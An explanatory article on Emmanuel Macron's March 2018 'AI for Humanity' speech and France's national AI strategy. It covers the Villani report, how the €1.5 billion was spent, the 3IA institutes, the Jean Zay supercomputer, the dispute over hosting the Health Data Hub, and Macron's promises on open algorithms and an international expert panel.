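# Macron's "AI for Humanity" speech at the Collège de France (March 2018)

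## What was the speech, and what led to it?

On 29 March 2018 Emmanuel Macron, then in his first year as President of France, announced a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in a speech at the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris. He spoke at the end of a day-long conference, "AI for Humanity", where the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani presented a report on AI he had written for the prime minister. Macron promised more than €1.5 billion of public money by the end of his term in 2022, a research programme under Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and wider access to public data. French officials call the resulting strategy SNIA, from the French initials for "national AI strategy".

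*Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), the account in the Collège de France's own newsletter, and Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* both date the speech to 29 March 2018. Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018) mistakenly gives 30 March.

### Why France wanted a strategy

Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy across the ministries, said the world woke up to AI in 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game go. Pailhès told parliament's office for science and technology assessment (OPECST) that South Korea then mobilised fast, and that Barack Obama, near the end of his presidency, wanted to raise American public and private spending on AI to $80 billion (*Audition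 de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

French officials saw the United States and China as the countries to catch up with. A week after the speech, Villani described their advantages to members of parliament in OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018). The American companies had data from users all over the world, the money to hire the best-known researchers, and a long head start in hardware. Villani put the gap in hardware investment between the United States and all of Europe at several tens of billions of dollars. China had begun later, but its state and companies shared the same goals, and no other country had produced real rivals to Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. Pailhès cited a press figure of $13.5 billion over three years for the Chinese government's spending. France's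 €1.5 billion over five years looks small beside that, though he pointed out that it covered only additional spending and excluded the laboratories France already funded.

Meanwhile, French researchers were going to work for foreign companies. Technologist's *France leads a new revolution* lists some of the best known: Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory; Luc Julia, who co-created Apple's voice assistant Siri; and Nicolas Koumchatzky, who led Twitter's AI group. It is harder to say how many others left. Pailhès quoted an estimate that 22,000 people worldwide held a doctorate and could work on AI in 2017, most of them in California, China, New York and London. This suggests that the profession was small and mobile, but doesn't show how many researchers had left France.

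Researchers could also change employer without leaving Paris. On the day of the conference, DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung announced research investments in France, and IBM said it would expand its own. Villani welcomed the news but said his colleagues feared that these laboratories would absorb the staff of the public ones. A member of the public asked him whether France could lead while accommodating American and Asian giants. Villani saw no contradiction. He said the companies came because France had people worth hiring, and that protectionism would lose their interest. His answer depends on public research becoming attractive enough to keep its staff, which he called the most urgent priority.

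Pailhès gave OPECST two main reasons for the state to step in. AI was moving economic value from established firms to new ones, and the government wanted that value to end up in France. He also thought that political influences from Asia and commercial ones from North America were shaping the technology, and that Europe had to assert its own model. He gave two secondary aims, avoiding dependence on foreign systems in strategic uses and improving living and working conditions, and conceded that there was still work to do on the latter.

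### The reports of March 2017

The preparation began under Macron's predecessor, François Hollande. Axelle Lemaire, the secretary of state for digital affairs, and her colleague for higher education and research ran an exercise called France IA, which brought research bodies, established businesses and start-ups together in working groups. According to France Stratégie, the government's policy-analysis agency, the groups had two months to set out broad guidelines on research and training, technology transfer to industry, and the effects of AI. Hollande received their report on 21 March 2017.

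Six days earlier, Parliament had produced its own study, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("for a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), by a deputy and a senator (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017). Villani later credited them with insisting that AI needs to be explained to people outside the field. Lemaire's report had made a similar point about citizens.

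France IA was already called a national strategy, but Hollande left office less than two months after receiving it. It was also more modest than Macron's plan. Villani told OPECST that it provided for €1.5 billion over about ten years, while Macron's government promised the same amount within one presidential term.

### The Villani mission

Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, entered parliament for Macron's party in June 2017. That September the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked him to develop an AI strategy for France and Europe. According to the published report, Villani (2018), the mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. It was originally planned for four months, but Villani extended it because the subject proved so complicated. The extra time also let his team do preparatory work with the government before Macron announced anything.

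The small team included Inria research director Marc Schoenauer, an engineer from the defence procurement agency, and several staff of the French Digital Council, an advisory body. They heard from about 450 people in France and abroad, and another 1,600 took part in an online consultation. Villani went to Germany, Italy, Portugal, China, Britain and Israel. The team also drew on the two reports of March 2017 and on work by the data protection authority, the CNIL.

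The French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on the word *sens*, which means both "direction" and "meaning"; the English edition is called *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. Villani summed up the contents in three words: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. By experimentation he meant giving researchers and public bodies the money and legal room to try things out, and getting them used to doing so, for instance by relaxing the rules for self-driving vehicles on well-mapped local sites. Sharing covered knowledge and, above all, data, since the AI systems of the time learned from large collections of examples. Sovereignty meant that France and Europe should decide for themselves which sectors to favour and which values to write into algorithms, rather than become second-rank players that accept technology on others' terms.

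Villani put data first among his proposals. He argued that one patient's medical file is of little use to research unless it can be compared with many others. People will share their files only if they trust the system, and he expected the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, due to apply from May 2018, to create that trust. The state could then push for sharing in four priority sectors (health, mobility, the environment and defence), where he thought organisations would otherwise keep their data to themselves. Mission Villani's official summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), added that Europe did not necessarily need a "European Google" to find its place and should invent its own model.

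Marie-Noëlle Battistel, a deputy, objected at the April hearing that the report covered data at length but software rather little. Villani replied that algorithms circulate freely among researchers, so the advantage lies with whoever has the data and can run experiments. He cited a medical study that a witness had shown him, in which the results depended far more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm. A single study from one field is weak evidence for the central choice in a national policy, and Villani's own remarks about hardware pointed to another scarce resource.

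The team recommended four to six AI research centres across the country, with more money and less administration for research, and suggested Inria as national coordinator. Villani admitted that the part on employment was the vaguest, because economists start from different assumptions and reach different conclusions. The team proposed training and trials in that area. They thought AI could help the environment through better management of energy and farming, but noted that it also uses electricity and requires polluting infrastructure. They wanted women to make up 40% of students in digital subjects within two years, a target Villani called ambitious.

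The ethics part proposed an independent committee modeled on France's national bioethics committee. When Villani presented this part to parliament, he said the "singularity", the idea of an AI that becomes autonomous, was no danger now or for a long time to come. He said his whole team and every European expert on the subject shared this view, but he offered no evidence that they did. He worried instead about business practices that widen inequality and about deliberate manipulation, citing Cambridge Analytica, the firm then being criticized for targeting voters with personal data.

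The report contained no cost estimates. Villani said the team had made many calculations, but that research, defence, transport and training involve such different orders of magnitude that totalling them would have been like adding cabbages to carrots. That left Macron to put a figure on the strategy.

### The conference

Villani and Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, opened the day. About fifteen French and foreign experts spoke that morning, many in pairs. Cassard reproduces the full programme.

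The first session dealt with research and training. LeCun, by then at both Facebook and New York University, discussed the appeal of public research with Frédérique Vidal, the minister responsible for it. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed the limits of neural networks with Stéphane Mallat, who held the Collège's chair in data sciences. To demystify the subject, Mallat explained that a learning algorithm is a sequence of instructions with a very large number of parameters that are not set in advance. Training adjusts them so that the algorithm makes as few errors as possible on known examples, with the aim of producing correct answers on new data. The hard part is finding regularities among millions of variables.

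In the second session, on AI's effects on society, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke about biased data, faulty algorithms and their consequences for democracy. Villani later described one of her cases to parliament. Public schools in some American states had rated teachers by algorithm, but the scores proved unstable and some good teachers lost their jobs. Ran Balicer from Israel talked about health, and Latanya Sweeney of Harvard discussed citizens and their data with Mahjoubi.

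The last discussions were about economic policy. Sam Altman, co-founder of OpenAI, debated world competition with Antoine Petit, the president of the CNRS, France's largest public research organisation. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, discussed how a country might produce AI champions.

Alain Prochiantz, who ran the Collège de France, opened the second part of the day by complaining that France spent 2.25% of its national income on research and development, while many countries had passed 3%. After Villani presented his report, Anja Karliczek, the German minister for education and research, and Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, stressed Europe's role before Macron gave the last speech.

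### The speech and its four axes

Macron argued that AI was a "technological, economical, social and obviously ethical revolution" (in Digital Watch's translation) and that it was happening now, not in 50 or 60 years. He said France could take part because it already had talented people and excellent training in mathematics and computer science. But according to Campus France, he also said that France attracted employers partly because its researchers cost less than those elsewhere, and that the supply of researchers might run out.

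He then set out four axes:

1. France would strengthen its AI research, above all by training, keeping and attracting talent. This was the place for the Inria programme, a network of four or five university-based institutes, individual chairs for leading researchers and a doubling of AI training in higher education.
2. The state would open up data so that French AI champions could emerge and grow. PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018) lists a "health data hub" among the plans.
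3. Public money, French and European, would go to projects in sectors where France could hope to compete internationally, from health to mobility.
4. France would help to frame the political and ethical debate about AI, with the aim of common rules and a common understanding. Macron floated an independent world body of experts, on the model of the UN's climate panel.

Much of this came from Villani, including the research centres, Inria's role and the emphasis on health and transport data. Macron's proposal on ethics was broader than the national committee Villani's team had designed, because he also wanted international expertise.

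In the published accounts, the risk Macron names most plainly is the loss of talent. In the passage on ethics that Cassard quotes, he describes a debate that France must help to frame but does not list particular harms. Villani gave the warnings about inequality and voter manipulation at the parliamentary hearing. Macron also discussed the strategy in an interview with the American magazine *WIRED*, which is separate from the speech.

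The government later merged the axes on data and funding, leaving three. Pailhès also gave the programme a French name, *IA pour l'Humanité*, because of the law on the use of the French language, but the ministries kept the English logo.

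## Where did the €1.5 billion go, and what did it do for research?

The €1.5 billion of public money for 2018 to 2022 included nearly €400 million for project calls and innovation challenges. Cassard reports that the state would pay for these through its Fund for Innovation and Industry. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* mentions another €500 million of private funding.

The public money was extra funding for AI, as Pailhès had said, but most of it was already in the state's budget. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, ministries redirected money from their own budgets and drew on existing funds for investment, public-service reform and skills. This let the government announce measures and start them quickly without setting up new schemes.

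It also made the money hard to follow. The general funds supported many projects in which AI was only one part, and officials had to decide how much of each to count. When the court asked for figures in 2025, the responsible administrations had great difficulty reconstructing them. The private money is even harder to trace. The court found that the government's figures for it changed from one announcement to the next and lacked a rigorous method, and it could not establish a reliable total.

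### Planned and committed money

Programmed funds are planned in a budget. They become committed when the state legally promises them to a recipient, and paid when it transfers them. The Cour des comptes compares the programmed and committed amounts for the first phase, but warns that the committed amounts are approximate. It gives no total for payments, some of which continued until 2025. The last column below is derived from its figures.

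| Area | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Committed as % of programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | 132% |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | 89% |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | 132% |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | 29% |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** | **83%** |

The state committed €255 million less than it had planned. The economy budget fell €276 million short, and training outside doctorates got nothing. Research received €143 million more than planned, so its share of the total rose from 29% to 46%.

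Pailhès gave OPECST a different breakdown in September 2019: about €700 million for research, €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy, with roughly a tenth of the total for public services. The difference probably comes from the "grand challenges", a programme of innovation projects that the court places under the economy. *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), the research ministry's press kit, instead includes €100 million for these challenges in a research budget of €665 million. Subtracting €100 million from the court's economy line leaves €290 million, the same as Pailhès's figure. Adding it to the court's planned amounts for research and higher education gives €673 million, close to the ministry's total. If this is right, the apparent drop in research funding from €700 million to €588 million comes from how the challenges were classified rather than from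 a cut.

The armed forces ministry managed the defence money itself, and the Cour des comptes concluded that this spending was never really integrated into the wider strategy. The main defence project, ARTEMIS.IA, is a secure French system for analysing very large amounts of military data, and military intelligence staff have had a first working version since 2023. The ministry also funded work with public research bodies, and Inria's defence unit, set up in March 2020, has run more than 70 projects, nearly all on AI.

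Two public-service schemes received about €80 million each: the Health Data Hub, a platform for sharing health data with researchers, and a call for projects from government departments. The call supported 46 projects, including tools to spot fake online reviews and to reduce errors in sending out traffic fines. The court found the projects interesting but isolated, with little effect on how the administration works.

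### The national research programme

On 28 November 2018, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche set two goals for the research programme Macron had promised under Inria. France was to gain a lasting place among the world's top five countries in AI and rank first in Europe for AI research. Inria would propose measures, coordinate the bodies carrying them out, run the network of new institutes and help researchers start companies. The government formally gave it the coordinating role in June 2019.

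Inria did not control most of the money, however. The National Research Agency (ANR) organised the calls and paid the grants, while universities led the institutes. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in steering or delivering the strategy, and some of their roles were not clearly defined. The national coordinator had a staff of little more than one deputy. The court thought the strategy may have been less effective because these bodies did not agree on the state's priorities or how to pursue them.

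Between 2018 and 2022, the Carnot institutes and the technological research institutes, two networks that connect public laboratories with industry, spent about €160 million on research with companies, almost all of it in AI. That was four times the 2018 forecast.

### The 3IA institutes and the chairs

Macron had promised four or five university-based institutes, and in April 2019 an international jury chose four, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. The institutes signed their funding agreements in the summer of 2020 and only really began work in 2021, three years after the speech. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche had set aside €100 million for them and expected contributions from public institutions and companies to bring the total to €300 million.

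The money went largely into chairs, grants that each support one researcher's programme. The institutes have 150 chairs: 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Another 43 outside the institutes followed in 2020, including four that the defence innovation agency co-financed. The total of 193 exceeded the ministry's target of 190, up from about twenty chairs in 2018.

Inria estimates, in figures the Cour des comptes repeats, that the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers in four years and funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They also signed over a hundred partnerships with companies. They had less success with start-ups, proposing six and launching three.

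The jury's decision to leave out Paris-Saclay was controversial from the start. Villani told OPECST that Saclay had an international reputation as one of the best AI centres in France, and asked whether its status might change. Pailhès said that, as far as he knew, there would be no second round in the near future, but Saclay would still belong to the wider research network. The court later criticised the selection method, saying the jury had looked too much at the content of the proposals and too little at the lasting strengths of the universities behind them. The institutes also started so late that, in a fast-moving field, their research plans risked being out of date.

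### Training and doctoral places

Macron promised to double AI training in higher education. Villani had wanted to triple the number of students specialising in AI within three years, according to *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (ARY News, 2018), an AFP story.

Eighteen months after the speech, Pailhès could not tell OPECST how many such students there were. He pointed instead to the number of master's degrees in AI, which had risen from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018. Most of that growth must have come before the strategy could have any effect. The counting method may also have changed, since the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche lists 18 "specialised" degrees in 2016 but includes degrees with AI as a major subject in its 35 for 2018.

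Students were keen to study AI. Pailhès said it was the most popular final-year option at French engineering schools, so much so that one school was struggling to fill courses on energy and water. Villani said the obstacle was instead the government's lack of effective ways to influence university courses, and Pailhès agreed that the universities' autonomy made it difficult even to count students.

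The government never carried out this part of the plan, so the €128 million for it went unspent. Inria estimates that the 3IA institutes trained more than 13,000 people a year through their own teaching, but this is hard to compare with a promise to double university training without knowing how long or how advanced the courses were. The state also cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation, although the prime minister had announced its launch in October 2021. The Cour des comptes thought this had delayed the use of AI in schools and universities by several years.

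The plan did better on doctorates. The government wanted to support 500 new doctoral students in AI each year instead of 250, which would have meant an extra 1,000 over four years. The court counts about 300 doctoral contracts and about 100 theses in partnership with companies. Adding the researchers funded by the 3IA institutes brings the total to at most 900 people, some of whom already had doctorates. The government may therefore have come close to its target, but these figures aren't enough to be sure.

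### Recruiting researchers from abroad

The chairs were meant mainly to attract leading researchers, but the results were weak. Only 8% of chairholders at the 3IA institutes, about twelve people, are international. The Cour des comptes concluded that recruitment from abroad, notably through the Choose France scheme, had fallen short of the government's ambitions. People involved told the court that salaries were unattractive and that newcomers got no help settling in.

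Pailhès told OPECST early on that the 3IA chairs were worth between €250,000 and €1 million per researcher, less than a European Research Council grant. The biggest names in the field could get chairs worth €5 million to €20 million in the United States or even Canada. The 3IA chairs could help good researchers already in France, but they were unlikely to attract a star from Stanford or Montreal.

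Pay was a problem from the start of a researcher's career. Villani's report had called for the state to double the salaries of young researchers and engineers, according to ARY News. Macron had counted low salaries among France's attractions for employers, and they may help explain why foreign companies were keener to come than foreign academics.

The government hoped to benefit from those companies. If they were going to hire researchers away from public laboratories, Pailhès preferred that they do it in Paris rather than California. In five years, he said, those researchers might start a company, teach or return to public research. A new law on business growth also allowed public researchers to work part-time for a private company.

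### Jean Zay and Bloom

The strategy's most visible equipment is Jean Zay, a supercomputer on the Saclay plateau that the CNRS has run since 2019. It opened with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations per second. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche had promised more than 10 petaflop/s and over a thousand of the graphics processors used for AI. Facebook contributed $3 million, although the strategy aimed to reduce dependence on American companies.

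Jean Zay was still a modest machine by international standards. The Cour des comptes compares it with Summit in the United States (200 petaflop/s), Piz Daint in Switzerland (25) and Marconi 100 in Italy (22). Three extensions brought it to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022, but after each one researchers asked for more computing time than it could provide.

It was still a real change for many of them. Research teams, companies and public bodies could use the machine cheaply, or for free if they published their results, as the great majority did. Engineers at Jean Zay and in four regional centres helped them use it. The court says this combination of computing power and expert help later inspired the European Commission's AI Factories, which offer similar services across Europe. The machine's waste heat also warms the equivalent of 1,000 homes.

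Through the BigScience project, French research produced Bloom, a language model (a program that generates text from patterns in very large collections of writing). The court judged that Bloom performed about as well as GPT-3, the OpenAI model of the same generation. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, while Bloom led to no comparable product. The court says this was because nobody had the authority to follow up the project by bringing together a group of companies and enough money. It doesn't say how much money would have been enough, so it is hard to tell whether better management could have made up for OpenAI's greater resources.

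### The grand challenges and the AI Challenges

The economy line funded two "grand challenges" on AI, which the government's Innovation Council launched in July 2018 with about €30 million each over three years. One was on using AI to improve medical diagnosis, the other on making AI systems secure and reliable enough to certify. The Cour des comptes found that both slowed when their coordinators left, and that officials then tracked the money and results poorly.

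The medical challenge funded 17 projects, with mixed results. Its main project, run by the federation of medical specialties, spent very little of its budget, and several others were still open in June 2025. The certification challenge produced more. Its Confiance.ai programme published over a hundred software components for building trustworthy AI in industry, though some are more mature than others. The challenge also financed research on the safety of self-driving vehicles and helped French companies take part in setting European and international AI standards.

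The AI Challenges programme worked on a smaller scale. A sponsor, either a company or a public body, described a problem, and start-ups proposed AI solutions for it to test. About a dozen challenges supported ten companies and seven public bodies in the sectors Villani had picked out. An evaluation by the economy ministry found that sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. Nobody had rigorously checked whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use, so sponsors had little reason to rely on them.

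### Was it enough?

Claude de Ganay, who co-wrote Parliament's 2017 report, complained to Pailhès at the OPECST hearing that the funding fell well short of what was needed and that Chinese and American companies were taking France's young talent. Pailhès put the public effort at about €300 million a year, while his figure for the Chinese government comes to $4.5 billion. The European Commission wanted €20 billion a year for Europe from public and private sources combined.

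The size of the budget mattered for chairs and computing, but it doesn't explain the failures in training and the economy, where the government left €404 million of its planned spending uncommitted. More money would have helped there only if ministries had also had working schemes to spend it on.

The short duration of the funding did more obvious damage to the research programme. The state relied on successive, time-limited calls for projects, which the Cour des comptes thought could scatter research instead of building lasting centres. The 3IA institutes had been fully operational for only about two years when their future came into question. Philippe Pradal, a deputy, raised the matter with the research minister in a parliamentary question about the Nice institute, the Assemblée nationale's *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*. In June 2023 the state opened a call for "IA Clusters" to succeed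 the institutes. The ANR's *France2030 AMI IA Cluster Compte rendu* says the first round was reserved for the four existing institutes. The court called the transition long and erratic. Saclay's AI centre, DATAIA, eventually became a cluster too.

The court was more positive about the decision to put research first. In its April 2023 evaluation, it found that this priority had kept France from falling behind and that the strategy had sent a strong political signal. The evaluation covered only research and higher education, according to *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. The court also wanted funding to last longer and the centres to cooperate more closely.

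It seems plausible that France would have lost ground without the new chairs and Jean Zay, but the government kept few records that could prove it. In 2019 Pailhès could not say whether France ranked fifth or eighth in the world for AI research, and he was still working on indicators with Inria. He kept a table of about sixty actions to track whether ministries had started them. The court found in 2023 that later officials had gradually stopped collecting the indicators without replacing them.

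Even if the research policy worked, France may not get the economic benefit. OFCE (2023), an economics research centre at Sciences Po, warned that the country could become a laboratory for the world, paying the upfront costs of AI research while companies elsewhere used the results. Part of its evidence was that public bodies lead the French patent networks and have few foreign partners. The first phase of the strategy did little to reduce that risk. Pailhès told OPECST in 2019 that the government had no major instrument for spreading AI through the economy, and the government committed less than a third of the money planned for the economy line.

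## What did Macron promise on data, ethics and sovereignty, and was it kept?

Macron's promises on data, ethics and sovereignty all rested on the argument, close to Villani's, that whoever holds the data and writes the algorithms also decides whose values the algorithms follow. To have a say in those decisions, he argued, Europe had to develop AI itself, with its own data and under its own rules.

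He made only part of this case at the Collège de France. The rest comes from his interview with Nicholas Thompson of *WIRED*, published within days of the speech.

### The argument for a European model

In the speech, Macron named health as the best example of France's strength in data. He expected AI to help prevent illness, tailor treatment to each patient and cut costs, according to the translated passage in *The Regulation of Public Data*. He also hoped to start a European debate on opening large private databases for uses in the general interest. But he called opening data "inconceivable without a European framework protecting personal data", in the translation PSA BDP published.

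In the interview, Macron said he cared so much about data protection because the medical records that could make care more predictive could also show insurers which customers were likely to fall ill. Fierce Biotech's *France puts healthcare at heart of $1.8B AI strategy* quotes his warning that a trade in such data "could totally dismantle our national cohesion". For this reason he called AI a political revolution as well as a technological one.

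He then contrasted Europe with its two main competitors. In the United States, he said, companies were making private choices about collective values. Chinese companies were gathering data under a government "whose principles and values are not ours", as EUobserver's *EU in race to set global artificial intelligence ethics standards* (2018) quotes him. He thought Europe could agree on its own preferences and reconcile them with universal values. He had raised the question in Beijing that January, after seeing how much data China collected. According to The Jakarta Post's *Macron wants Europe to forget Facebook fears, embrace AI* (2018), he said the EU had to decide on a model for using data and quickly create a single market for its own data companies.

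In effect, Macron proposed defending European values in two ways, by building a European industry and by regulating everyone who does business in Europe. *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (Mawad, 2018) reports his prediction in the interview that the internet giants would have to set up legal entities in Europe and submit to its rules. If regulation works, Europe can protect some of its values without having leading tech companies of its own. Regulation works less well when a foreign supplier must also obey its home government, a problem France soon met with its health data.

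### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub was the main attempt to widen access to data, which Villani had put first among his proposals. Macron announced it at the conference as one of the strategy's strong points, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. It was meant to give researchers and companies a simpler, secure way to use health data from many sources, especially the national health data system (SNDS).

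The government presented the Health Data Hub project in October 2018 and founded the Hub in July 2019 as a public interest group, a legal form that lets several organisations run a public service together. In a document released by Health Data Hub (2024), its planners say they finished a study of possible data hosts in February 2019, which considered security, performance, cost and delivery time. They chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without a competitive tender, according to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*.

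The Hub opened early, in April 2020, so researchers could use it during the pandemic, though only for a limited range of data. Critics objected that American authorities might obtain French medical records through Microsoft. In an order of 13 October 2020, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not lawfully leave the European Union and that nobody could completely rule out a request from American intelligence services. The Cour des comptes says this required special precautions, supervised by the data protection authority, the CNIL.

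At the end of 2020 the government promised to move the Hub to a European host in less than two years, but it missed that deadline. Ministers argued that European alternatives of the same quality were hard to find, and the Hub's director, Stéphanie Combes, later said that a move did not seem possible before 2025. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that officials kept reviewing the French cloud offers but never showed Parliament the results.

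The state tightened its own rules on cloud services in 2021 and again in 2023, and began to require SecNumCloud, a demanding French security certification, for sensitive data. But the rules applied to new projects, so the Hub could stay with Microsoft.

The Hub lost its main purpose because of the dispute. In January 2022 the government stopped asking the CNIL to let the Hub hold a copy of the main SNDS databases, because it expected a refusal. The national health insurance fund, Cnam, had to keep supplying the data with no extra resources. In December 2023 the CNIL accepted Microsoft as a host for some health insurance data, but the deputy Aurélien Lopez-Liguori protested that French companies such as OVH and Scaleway could do the work without the same risk of foreign interference.

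#### Authorisation took months as well

Besides hosting, slow access to data was an obstacle. Anyone who wants to use French health data, including to train an AI system, needs approval for each project from a scientific and ethics committee and from the CNIL. Together with the wait for Cnam to process the data, this can take more than six months, which applicants often find too long.

The Cour des comptes thought the government had concentrated on sovereign hosting without properly weighing the medical and economic benefits of using the data against the actual risks. It also thought the government should have compared the Hub's data with equally sensitive data already stored on foreign clouds. This is a fair criticism of how officials made the decision, though it doesn't show that the risk was small. A leak of medical records can't be undone, and patients who lose trust in the system may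 refuse to share their data, as Villani had warned.

A government-commissioned review led by Jérôme Marchand-Arvier, a member of the Conseil d'État, reached a similar verdict in December 2023. It found that France was making too little use of its rich health data and that the organisations involved lacked trust in one another. It made about forty proposals, including one on where to host the copy of the SNDS, which it said the government had to settle first.

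#### The move to a French host

In 2024, Parliament passed a law on digital security known as SREN. Mondaq reports that it requires the Hub to move to a host with SecNumCloud certification by the end of 2026. The ordinary French certificate for health data hosts, which requires storage within the European Economic Area, would not be enough. SecNumCloud also restricts who may own and control the provider, to protect the data from foreign laws.

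In July 2025 the health minister, Yannick Neuder, announced a tender for sovereign hosting of the SNDS copy, with service due to begin in summer 2026. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* named OVHcloud, Outscale and Scaleway as possible candidates. That date slipped too, and in February 2026 the government said it would move the Hub away from Microsoft by the end of the year, according to Euronews (2026).

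In April 2026, the Hub chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, through an existing public purchasing contract for cloud services. The selection took two and a half months and covered more than 350 technical requirements (Health Data Hub, 2026). Mobile Europe suggests that Scaleway did not yet hold SecNumCloud certification when it won, so it would need to obtain it as well as transfer the data.

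After five years of delay, the quick selection may make the earlier excuses look weak. In November 2019, almost a year before the Conseil d'État's order, the Hub had already studied how to leave its host. But French cloud services may have improved a great deal during the delay, so the choice may have been much harder in 2022 than in 2026.

*France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (Pulse+IT, June 2026) reported that Scaleway would replace Azure early in 2027. On that timetable, the Hub is still moving in December 2026 and will narrowly miss the legal deadline. Hela Ghariani, who now runs the Hub, expects the new platform to speed up the use of SNDS data. The platform should ease the burden on Cnam, but researchers will still need approval for each project.

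Macron got his health data hub, but it did not provide the broad access he had wanted. Outside health, the government in 2018 invited proposals for sharing data between companies, or between companies and the state, and received more than 70 in two months. Seven years later, the Cour des comptes was still asking ministers to improve AI developers' access to data and to invest in sovereign storage.

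### The promise of open algorithms

Macron made his clearest promise on algorithms in the *WIRED* interview. He said the government would open the algorithms it used, and companies would have to open theirs if they wanted public money. EPIC, an American privacy group, welcomed this in its notice *French President* as support for algorithmic transparency, the principle that people should be able to learn how the algorithms that affect them work.

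Macron gave the example of the algorithm that helps allocate places in French higher education. He said students and parents had to be able to see how it reached its decisions to be confident that it was free of bias. He hoped openness would spread from there, with start-ups using it to attract customers and putting pressure on larger companies to follow.

Macron thought some bias was acceptable. According to Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018), he wanted to guarantee that algorithms did not discriminate by gender, age or other personal characteristics, except where he had chosen to do so on citizens' behalf or in front of them. A government might, for example, decide to favour poorer students. Voters cannot judge that choice if a programmer has hidden it in the code. Macron warned that people would eventually reject AI if the state treated such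 questions as less important than innovation.

Publishing the code for a simple set of rules lets a reader see which factors count and by how much. But in a system that learns from examples, much of the behaviour comes from parameters set in training, as Mallat had explained on the day of the speech. Finding bias in such a system requires access to the data or tests of the finished system, and access to health data would raise the privacy problems Macron wanted to avoid.

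Macron's promise to open the state's own algorithms was also not entirely new. Axelle Lemaire's 2016 digital law already required public bodies to publish the main rules of algorithms they used for decisions about individuals, but the law was difficult to apply.

Macron's own example was Parcoursup, the new admissions platform, and the government disclosed only part of how it worked. The higher education ministry published the platform's code in May 2018. But universities rank the applicants themselves, some with the help of their own software, and a law passed three weeks before the speech largely exempted those methods from disclosure. In April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether laws respect the constitution, held that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms. The ruling did not give applicants access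 to the universities' software.

It was also hard to know which other algorithms the state used, and people can hardly ask how an algorithm works if they don't know that an office is using it. Because no complete official list existed, an independent group, the Observatory of Public Algorithms, started publishing its own inventory in 2024.

The government's follow-up was weak from the beginning. In its November 2018 press kit, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche listed more transparent algorithms among the strategy's aims, but the section on ethics described training for engineers and international discussions, with no measure to open code. The Cour des comptes later found that the first phase had left aside most of what Macron announced outside research. The court mentions programmes that published software, such as the one on certifying AI systems, but no general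 rule requiring companies to open their algorithms in return for public money.

The state did build some capacity to examine private algorithms. An Inria pilot project called RegalIA supported PEReN, a government team that analyses how digital platforms work so that regulators can supervise them. This helps officials more than it helps the public, who still depend on what regulators choose to publish.

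Macron also told *WIRED* that he was "dead against" letting AI decide to kill, because a person must always be responsible. The armed forces set up a defence ethics committee in January 2020, and it gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. The committee only advises, so it doesn't determine what the armed forces will do.

### An "IPCC for AI"

Macron called the world body of experts he proposed in the speech a "GIEC" for AI, using the French initials of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists assess what published studies have established, without doing new research for the panel or setting climate policy, and governments approve the summaries. Cassard reports that Macron hoped a similar body of independent experts could track scientific developments in AI and help organise democratic debate about them.

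The comparison with climate science has limits. Climate scientists study a physical system and publish most of their evidence, whereas companies own much of the evidence about AI, and the technology can change while a panel is still writing its report. Questions such as which biases are acceptable also depend on political values, so experts can clarify them but not settle them.

In November 2018 Macron opened the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, in Paris. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (2018), he counts AI among the changes that could bring great progress in health, security and education but also create new challenges. According to the ministry's press kit, he repeated on 12 November that he wanted an international group to study the ethical, technological and scientific questions AI raises. France was already working on this with Canada,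 which held the G7 presidency that year and would hand it to France in 2019.

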